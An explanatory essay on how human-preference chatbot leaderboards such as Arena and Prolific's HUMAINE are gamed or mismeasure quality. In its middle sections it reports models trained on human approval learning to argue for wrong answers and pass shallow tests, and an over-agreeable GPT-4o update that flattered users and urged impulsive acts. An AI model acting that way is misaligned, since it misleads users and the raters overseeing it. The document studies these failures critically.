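Style control can also take away points that a model deserves. A tenant may prefer the longer answer about the deposit because it covers an exception that applies to them, and the formula can't distinguish that from a general preference for long answers. The four features also don't include flattery, a friendly tone or emojis, so a developer can still gain votes with those.

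### The best of 27 scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. They analysed data on about two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that visitors saw a Cohere model less often than its rivals. They disclose this interest, and most of their claims rest on data that others can check.

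Singh and colleagues' first claim is that Arena had an unstated policy of letting preferred companies test models privately. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores and publish only the model they chose. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site, and none from academic laboratories. They identified the developers by asking the models who had made them, so a few attributions may be wrong.

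LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena did not dispute the 27 variants, so the scale of the practice is settled. It is less clear whether smaller developers knew about it. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

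The second claim is that choosing the best of several private scores inflates the published one. This is true even if all the variants are identical. With n votes against well-known opponents of equal strength, a score has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of about 347/√n points. With 1,000 votes, that is 11 points. If a developer enters 27 copies of one model, some will be lucky and others unlucky, and the luckiest will land about two standard errors above the true score on average. A developer who publishes only that score gains about 22 points from luck:

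| Identical copies tested | Average gain from luck, 1,000 votes each | Average gain from luck, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because picking the best of several scores exploits that noise.

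The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and pointed out that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

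Much of this disagreement is about whether to count only the luck in the top variant's score or also its real advantage. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The variant with the highest score will be about 24 points above the group's average. Roughly 7 of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes. The other 17 reflect visitors' real preference for that variant. LMArena's estimate covers the luck, and it defended the real advantage by saying that a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

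That is a reasonable defence of testing, but a company that may enter only one model gets neither the luck nor the 17 points. Cohere's second experiment suggests how large the real gain can be. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is slightly more than noise alone would usually produce with so few votes, although the two intervals overlap.

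### Who gets the questions and votes

The third claim is that some developers get much more data from Arena than others. Each time a visitor uses a model through its developer's own servers, the developer receives the question. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. One model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's votes, while the peak for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Private variants bring in still more data. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

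LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that big companies make many of them. It also said that open models had 40.9% of the votes, and accused Singh and colleagues of leaving out models such as Llama. But Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, whose training data and code are also public. The shares they report for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Nobody disputes that the large companies received far more data than the small ones. Whether that is unfair depends on how equally a public leaderboard should treat its participants.

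More Arena data matters only if it helps a developer climb the ranking. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most.

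The critics reported this as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena rightly objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the figure is not a gain in Arena score. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena's data makes a model better at answering the kinds of questions asked there. Of the questions that Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, so a developer that has one month's questions already has some of the next month's.

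Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking when visitors' questions change. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a retired model that is good at Russian gets no benefit from that increase. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. This shows that the problem can occur, but not that it changed Arena's actual ranking. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

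### Llama 4 Maverick and the new rules

The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one developer tested 27 private variants before publishing one that ranked second. A few weeks before the study appeared, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick. An "experimental" version of it reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. However, Meta had released a different version to the public.

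Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did credit the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have missed that this was not the model on offer.

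Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised ones, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. When Arena tested the public version, that version ranked below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Wiggers's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*. The original score was for an experimental model that Meta's users could not get. More votes would not have corrected it, because visitors really did like that model. Style control would have removed some of the model's advantage, but not the part that came from emoticons.

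Arena has since changed several rules. In May 2025 LMArena said that every developer may test several variants, and announced a public list of retired models. It also promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The new votes reduce a lucky gain in the score but do not remove it if the old votes still count. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, a lucky gain of 13 points would shrink to about 8.

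Under its April 2026 policy, Arena labels the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, however many variants it tested. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking. These rules address what happened in the Maverick case.

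Arena has not adopted the two main proposals of Singh and colleagues, to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, for example three. The current policy sets no fixed limit, and a developer can withdraw an unreleased model during its test. In 2025 Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but its 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data". When a new model appears at the top, the public still cannot tell how many candidates its developer tested.

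## Whether raters reward correct answers

Arena's new rules make it harder for a developer to benefit from luck or special treatment, but they do not change what visitors notice when they vote. If a visitor prefers an answer that gives the wrong deadline for returning a deposit, Arena counts that vote like any other. Paid raters can miss such mistakes too, so preferences are a valid measure of correctness only if people usually notice wrong answers.

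### Two early experiments

Researchers tested this in 2023 and 2024, on models far weaker than today's. The exact error rates are out of date, but the experiments also measured how people judge answers, which has probably changed much less.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed Prolific workers 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Another group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the first group's scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most. False statements and misrepresenting information from the request lowered them much less.

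The researchers then used hidden instructions to vary how the models wrote, for example by telling them to sound unsure or authoritative. This gave them 1,500 new answers. Workers looked for errors again, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found:

| Tone of the answer | Workers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
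| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Each of the researchers' percentages comes from only 50 to 60 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% could not. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, but bias could explain a gap that large only if most of the errors they found were not real.

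The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes' work. This leaves little time for searching, and is about as long as some of Google's contractors had to audit an answer from Bard.

Workers' general impressions also affected the errors they marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A buyer who asks for separate scores for accuracy, style and relevance may therefore get three scores that largely reflect the same overall impression.

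Asking raters about errors may still help. Workers who had gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than did scores from people who had never seen the list. Part of this difference may arise because the same person marked the errors and gave the score.

A year later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a model on judgements like these. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they trained small models either to answer questions about long passages, by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, or to write short programs. They hired 35 people on Upwork to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. For each task, the raters judged answers that the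 models gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which answers were which.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model built on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

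Raters approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote.

The raters had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most adults around 15 minutes to read. The raters could search for a relevant paragraph but not read the whole passage, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

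Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a serious objection to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined its code and found that the reward model for the reading task was never given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. They also found that the software cut the passages so short that the model being trained couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 86 to 88% of examples. A model trained this way may well learn to be persuasive instead of correct. When the critics fixed these problems in the version that used Arena votes, they found no evidence for the original claims.

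The critics do not dispute the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Nor do they dispute that people accepted many more wrong answers when those answers came with better arguments. But because of their objection, the reading experiments no longer show that ordinary training produces well-argued wrong answers.

The critics did not rerun the programming experiment, but its reward did not come from human raters. In a pilot, the students mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The experiment shows that a model trained against shallow checks gets better at passing them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

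### Surge AI's audit of 500 votes

In a December 2025 post titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, Surge AI argued that Arena's visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds and click on the longer, bolder or more cheerful one. Surge had analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them.

The post describes two of these votes. In the first, a visitor asked about a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer placed it at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the second, the winning answer stated that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's area of about 64.

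These are real errors, and the baker could have found theirs with a calculator. But two chosen examples don't show how common such votes are. The 52% figure is also hard to interpret, because Surge does not say who judged the 500 votes, how it selected them, whether the judges knew which answer had won, or how they settled disagreements among themselves. Surge's heading calls the votes "52% Wrong", but some of the judges' disagreements with voters may have been about taste. The visitor who asked the question may also know better than an outside judge what kind of answer they needed.

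Surge's 52% disagreement rate is also suspiciously high if every vote was a choice between two answers. A judge who tossed a coin would disagree with about 50% of such votes, so Surge's judges would have agreed with Arena's visitors no more often than by chance. Visitors can't be voting at random in general, because every model would then have about the same score, and Arena's scores differ by hundreds of points. Surge may have chosen unusually close or contested votes. It may also have included ties and rejections of both answers. Exact agreement would then be less likely by chance, so 48% agreement would be better than chance, though still poor.

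Surge has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells blind preference tests and advertises one in which Microsoft used its raters on 1,276 tasks to show that people preferred the model MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In May 2026 it also launched Antidote, a leaderboard that it promotes as an alternative to Arena. Surge says Antidote's expert raters read every word, check every citation and run every piece of code. So Surge accepts ranking models by human preference if the raters are qualified and take their time. That position is sensible, but a careful comparison of its raters with Arena's visitors on the same answers would support it much better than the 500 votes do.

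### Arena's factuality ranking

Arena has accepted part of the criticism. When it introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026, it wrote that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect whether an answer is true. The new ranking combines votes with automated fact-checking, but readers have to switch it on, and the standard text ranking still depends on votes alone.

Arena first draws a random sample of the comparisons that visitors have voted on. A program breaks each answer into individual claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. For instance, it would keep a statement of the US president's age but skip the opinion that the president is doing a good job. It also skips invented details in a story.

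AI search agents then look for evidence online and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates using claims it has already established as true or false. For example, if only 80 of 100 claims that the agents rated at 90% are true, Arena lowers such ratings to about 80%.

The average probability for an answer's claims becomes its truth score, t. Arena converts the gap between two answers into a result between 0 and 1:

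factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B) / T))

A result of 0.5 is a tie, and a result near 1 is a clear win for A. The constant T determines how large a gap in factuality A needs for a clear win. Arena sets T so that the factuality results vary as much as human votes do. Since a vote is usually a full win or a full loss, many factuality results must also lie near 0 or 1, and even a modest gap can count as a clear win.

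Arena then looks for the set of model scores that best explains both kinds of result. A loss is a number that shows how badly the scores fit the data, and Arena's computer minimises a combination of two losses:

total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality results + a small penalty

The penalty discourages extreme scores. The weight w is 25% by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that this is meant to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while respecting what people like.

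With only two models, if each loss is an average over its own comparisons and the penalty is negligible, the best scores correspond to a weighted average of the two win rates. Suppose model A wins 60% of the votes against model B but only 40% of the factuality comparison. Its combined win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, and its lead shrinks from 70 points to 35. A would have to fall to 20% on factuality to lose its lead. If it led by only 5 points on votes, however, a factuality win rate below about 48% would put it behind B. Small differences in accuracy can therefore change the order of Arena's closely ranked leading models, but a model that visitors strongly prefer can stay ahead even if it is much less accurate.

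### Answers that claim nothing

A chatbot can avoid every false statement by refusing to say anything. Arena has to decide what to do with such answers, and it distinguishes four cases:

| Checkable claims | Result on factuality |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | The answer with the higher truth score does better |
| One answer makes some, and they are true on the whole | Tie |
| One answer makes some, and they are false on the whole | The answer with the claims loses |
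| Neither answer makes any | No factuality result, though the vote still counts |

An answer that makes no claims can therefore never lose on factuality. If a tenant asks about deposits and one chatbot correctly explains the law while another only says to see a lawyer, they tie on factuality. Arena relies on visitors' votes to mark down the unhelpful answer. That will probably work for outright refusals, which visitors notice at once. It may work less well for an answer that sounds helpful but contains nothing definite enough to check.

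The averaging can also give a more harmful answer a higher score. Suppose one answer makes ten claims about deposits and gets only the deadline wrong, while another makes five claims and gets only the year of an old law wrong. If the agents judge every claim correctly, the first answer scores 90% and the second 80%, although the first would do the tenant more harm. A developer could also raise its chatbot's truth scores by having it add obvious facts to every answer, because each added true claim raises the average.

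Arena describes its fact-checking as "very pedantic" and says that people would usually prefer an informative answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is completely true. This is a good reason not to rank models by factuality alone. Rating how much each error matters would help more, but is harder to automate.

### What two million claims showed

By the launch, the agents had labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 comparisons in the text ranking and 40,000 in the ranking of models that search the web. Text answers contained an average of five checkable claims, 87% of them true, while search answers contained nearly ten, 89% of them true.

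Even at those percentages, errors add up over an answer. If mistakes occurred independently, an answer with five claims that were each 87% likely to be true would contain at least one false claim about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵). An answer with ten claims at 89% would contain at least one about 69% of the time. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult answers, which would make the true shares lower, but visitors to Arena must still often be choosing between answers when at least one contains an error.

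Answers to legal and government questions had the lowest share of true claims of any field, while those in mathematics had a high share. Few visitors know the law, so they probably also find the legal errors hard to spot.

Most of the models that visitors liked best lost points as Arena increased the weight on factuality. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gained points or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lost points or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 lost many points. Visitors' approval of nearly every company's models rose over time, but only OpenAI's leading models also became steadily more factual.

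Arena found a weak positive correlation across models between visitors' preferences and factual accuracy. A model's popularity is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, which matters to buyers who use the standard ranking to choose a chatbot for legal or medical questions.

The weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that voters are careless. They also care whether an answer is clear, complete and relevant, so a careful voter would sometimes prefer a slightly less accurate one. If models differ little in accuracy, even voters who notice every error will produce only a weak correlation, because other qualities decide most votes. The correlation also compares whole models, so it doesn't show how often voters chose the less truthful of two answers. That rate would test Surge's complaint more directly. Arena has the data to calculate it for all 130,000 text comparisons, and could repeat the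 calculation for those in which one answer was much less truthful than the other.

### What the automated checker may get wrong

Automated checking is often better than a quick human judgement, as it was in Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini's sentences. But DeepMind's AI fact-checker was still wrong about 12% of the time. That error rate would be a problem for Arena, where supposedly only 13% of the claims in text answers are false, because the checker would make nearly as many mistakes as there are false claims to find. Arena's checker may be considerably more accurate, but the launch post gives no error rate for it.

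A checker's random mistakes mostly make models look more alike. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones. A model whose claims are 90% true will score 87.5%, and one whose claims are 86% true will score 84.5%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, but the order stays the same.

The models' order can change if the checker's mistakes affect some models more than others. If the first model tends to discuss subjects on which the web has little evidence, the checker might reject 10% of its true claims instead of 5%. The model then appears to be right 83% of the time and falls behind the less accurate one. Calibration may not prevent this, because the probabilities can be right on average but too low for claims about local tenancy law and too high for misconceptions that many websites repeat.

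Separating a claim from the rest of its answer can also change its meaning. "The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit" may be true in the tenant's city and false in another. If the program drops the sentence that names the city, the search agents may check the wrong law. The checker also does not detect omissions. Every claim in an answer can be true even if the answer leaves out the one exception that applies to the tenant.

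The search agents are built on language models, so they may also share the mistakes of the chatbots they check. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Favouritism is less likely when an agent checks one claim against web pages than when it chooses between whole answers, because it has outside evidence to consult. Still, Arena could reassure its readers by naming the models behind the agents and having people check a random sample of verdicts for each major developer.

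### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

Agreeing too readily with the user is harder to detect than a false deadline, which a search agent can look up, because an answer can encourage a bad decision without making a false claim. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

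The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes favour agreeable answers when they give this feedback. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

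The suspicion is plausible because training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how a slant in preference data carries over into a reward model and from there into a chatbot's behaviour. A standard formula gives an idea of the size of the effect. When a developer trains a chatbot to earn more reward while limiting how far it may move from its original behaviour, the ideal result is

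new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

Here the developer chooses β, and a smaller β allows a larger change. Suppose that 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. A reward model that reproduces this preference scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise from 1 to 1 to about 58 to 1. The chatbot then flatters 98% of the time, although 40% of users prefer the frank answer. Developers usually stop training before the chatbot reaches this theoretical result. Other rewards may also discourage flattery, which is why weakening OpenAI's main signal could matter so much.

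Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave positive results. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague impressions against the positive numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

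The A/B test may have measured users' reactions quite accurately. A tenant who is told that the landlord is certainly in the wrong may be pleased and press thumbs-up, then lose the case months later, when nobody connects the loss with the rating. OpenAI said in its first explanation, on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, promised to improve its other tests, including the A/B tests, and planned to let volunteers try certain updates early. The biggest change was that OpenAI could now stop a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality,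 even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.

Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. The rule may also block some good updates, because a small group of employees may dislike a change that would help most users. OpenAI can reduce this risk by asking testers to record the conversations that trouble them, so that others can judge the same answers without knowing which version produced them.

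## Prolific's HUMAINE study: how the choice of raters changes the result

A few testers at OpenAI may want different things from a chatbot than most users do, and any other group of raters can also be unrepresentative. Arena's published votes can't show how much this matters, because they don't include the voters' age or background. Prolific has these details for its panel and used them to build HUMAINE, a public ranking of chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how the ranking works and reports results for the first 28 models.

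### Two conversations at once

Petrova and colleagues paid 23,404 people in the US and UK £9 an hour to compare the models. They recruited from 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political camps in the US and supporters of five parties in the UK. The groups overlap, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, could take part three times, once for each group.

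Participants chose their own topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns. Half of the conversations lasted six turns or more. Every message went to both models so that neither got an easier conversation, but this meant a follow-up question might suit only one of the answers. For example, if a tenant asks about getting a deposit back and only one model mentions a deadline for returning it, a follow-up question about the deadline also goes to the model that never mentioned it.

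Participants then answered five questions, choosing one model or a tie each time. Four questions covered how well the models did the task, how they communicated, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asked for an overall winner.

During the conversation, GPT-4o mini checked for one-word messages, repeated pasting and other signs of low effort, and warned participants who showed them. Fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed for receiving three warnings. This is a fairly weak check, because someone can chat diligently and still answer the five questions at random.

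### Ties and overlapping groups

HUMAINE uses a version of Arena's Bradley-Terry method that treats a tie as a separate outcome. For each of the five questions, the probability that a participant chooses model A over model B is

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here η is A's advantage over B for that participant, and ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. The probability of a tie has the same denominator, with ν as the numerator. If two models are equally good, η is 0 and the probability of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), so a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%.

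The advantage η starts with the difference between the two chatbots' general scores. The statistical model then adds separate small adjustments to each chatbot's score for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. It estimates all of these together. Suppose younger people like A and are also more likely to be Democrats. A simple count would show that Democrats like A, even if politics made no difference. The joint estimate compares Democrats with other people of the same age, so it can attribute the preference to age. The statistical model also shrinks the adjustments towards zero when the groups barely differ, which keeps a few odd votes in a small group from looking like a real difference.

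Adding up three separate effects assumes that being over 55, for instance, changes a Labour supporter's preferences in the same way as a Conservative's. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on tie rates, or how often people call a tie. Among Americans, the effects of age and politics were nearly independent, and their interaction accounted for 7% of the variation between groups. Among Britons, the interaction of politics and ethnicity accounted for about half, and it moved one group's tie rate by 8.5 percentage points. But some of these groups were tiny, with only 26 observations from black supporters of Reform UK. In a sample that small, chance alone typically moves a 10% tie rate by about 6 percentage points. The test also didn't cover which model people prefer, so the assumption could still fail there.

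### Reweighting to the census

Once the researchers know what each group prefers, they can estimate what the whole population would prefer. Suppose 60% of younger raters and 42% of older raters prefer model A to model B. The result depends on how many of each there are:

| | Share who are younger | Calculation | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of raters | 70% | 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 42% | 54.6% |
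| Population | 40% | 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 42% | 49.2% |

A wins in the sample but loses in the population, even though people's preferences are the same in both. With these preferences, A wins whenever younger people make up more than about 44% of the people counted. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would only make the wrong result look more certain.

HUMAINE applies the same idea by weighting each group's estimated bonus or penalty by the group's share of the population. Neither country's census records party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

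Reweighting makes the result less precise because it relies heavily on the groups with too few raters. If the sample above has 1,000 people, the 300 older ones account for 60% of the result, which is about as precise as one from 700 people sampled in the right proportions.

The correction also assumes that the older people on the panel resemble older people in general. Suppose that 42% of the older panel members prefer A, but 55% of all older people do, perhaps because those who never take online surveys have different tastes. The true figure for the population is then 57%, which is closer to the raw 54.6% than to the "corrected" 49.2%, and the correction wrongly puts A behind.

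### Age matters most, at least for ranks

For each model, the researchers measured how far its rank in a group differed from its overall rank. The average gap was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among Americans aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Ranks also vary by chance, but the groups were of broadly similar size, so chance is unlikely to explain why the gap for age was about twice as large as the other two.

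The difference between politics and ethnicity is too small to mean much. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier account of the project covering 27 models, reported moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and low disagreement between political ones, the opposite of the later order. It also reported that group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

A shift of 2.8 places can come from a small difference in taste. If 51% of people overall prefer one model to its neighbour, but only 49% of some group do, the two models swap places in that group's ranking, even though the group voted almost the same way as everyone else. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update from June 2026, estimates that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. These traits still change group rankings, because averaging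 thousands of votes cancels out individual quirks but leaves a group's slight preference. DeepSeek's models, for instance, ranked three or four places higher in the US than in the UK. A company choosing a chatbot for pensioners should look at the ranking for older people, but it can't predict from a customer's age which answer that customer will like.

Prolific now thinks people differ more in how they reach a verdict. Some prefer one model on every question, while others choose a winner they rate worse on trust. For the pairs of models that participants compared most often, a model's share of wins varies by 25 to 40 percentage points depending on which of these patterns the raters followed. But Prolific works out the pattern from the same answers it uses to determine the winner, so it can't yet use the pattern to explain the choice. It is giving participants psychological questionnaires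 to see whether something it can measure beforehand explains the choice better.

The ranking dates quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the original 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best under the study's assumptions. By June 2026 HUMAINE covered 51 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen to fifth. The differences between groups of raters may last longer than the ranking, though new models could change them too.

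### What a tie on safety means

Participants called a tie in 65% of their judgements on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of those on the overall winner. The leading models may be about equally safe, or the conversations may have given people nothing to judge these qualities by. A request for a recipe, for example, doesn't show whether a model would refuse a harmful request. Participants chose their own subjects, and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking.

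The form had no option for "this did not come up", so a tie on safety could mean either that the subject never arose or that the participant couldn't separate the models. If people could pick a winner on safety as often as they pick an overall winner whenever the subject arose, it would have to arise in 39% of conversations to produce the 65% tie rate. The same rate could also come from a safety question that always arises but is hard to answer. Health was the most common subject, and a participant may well trust two medical answers equally because they can't tell that one gives the wrong dose.

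The votes that were not ties are also hard to interpret. Prolific reports that a single general impression accounted for 65% of the variation across the five answers in the June 2026 data. Some people who chose a model as more trustworthy may therefore have just liked it more, much as the workers in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues marked irrelevant answers as false.

A buyer should not take the ties as evidence that the models are equally safe. Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised scenarios, such as sensitive topics or high-stakes advice. A tester could ask both models to help a tenant forge a deposit receipt, then ask raters which handled the request better. Assigning topics is less realistic than letting raters choose their own, but testers would need to do it only for safety, which self-chosen topics can't measure.

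Older participants also chose a tie more often. When picking the overall winner, people aged 18 to 34 chose a tie 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for people aged 55 and over. On task performance, the rates were 32% and 39%. The older participants may have been more cautious, noticed fewer differences, or asked for things where the differences mattered less. These explanations would call for different changes to a chatbot, and the tie rates don't show which are correct.

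### One vendor's panel

Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes HUMAINE's participants as a representative pool of real people. They are much better balanced than a self-selected crowd, but only on the characteristics Prolific chose, and all of them signed up for paid online studies. A few panel members also let a chatbot answer for them. The paper covers text conversations in two rich countries, and it lists gender, education and social class among the factors it left out.

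All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to this panel. Prolific's website presents HUMAINE alongside its evaluation and preference-data services. The study's main conclusion, that unrepresentative raters can hide important differences, is also a reason to buy from the company. The newer interest in psychology is commercially relevant too, because Prolific already lets researchers select participants by scores for how they think and behave.

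This doesn't make the findings wrong. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper, and Prolific has published the votes, so outsiders can recalculate the rank shifts. Prolific sensibly withholds the conversations because developers could train models on them, but this means outsiders can't check whether the answers people preferred were correct. The most useful test would have Prolific's panel and Arena's visitors judge the same models on the same questions, which would show how much of any difference between the rankings comes from the raters.

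### PRISM's wider sample

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, covered more of the world than HUMAINE with fewer people. It recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models in late 2023. The two studies are not fully independent, because PRISM also used Prolific's panel, and Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote the HUMAINE paper, advised on PRISM as a Prolific consultant.

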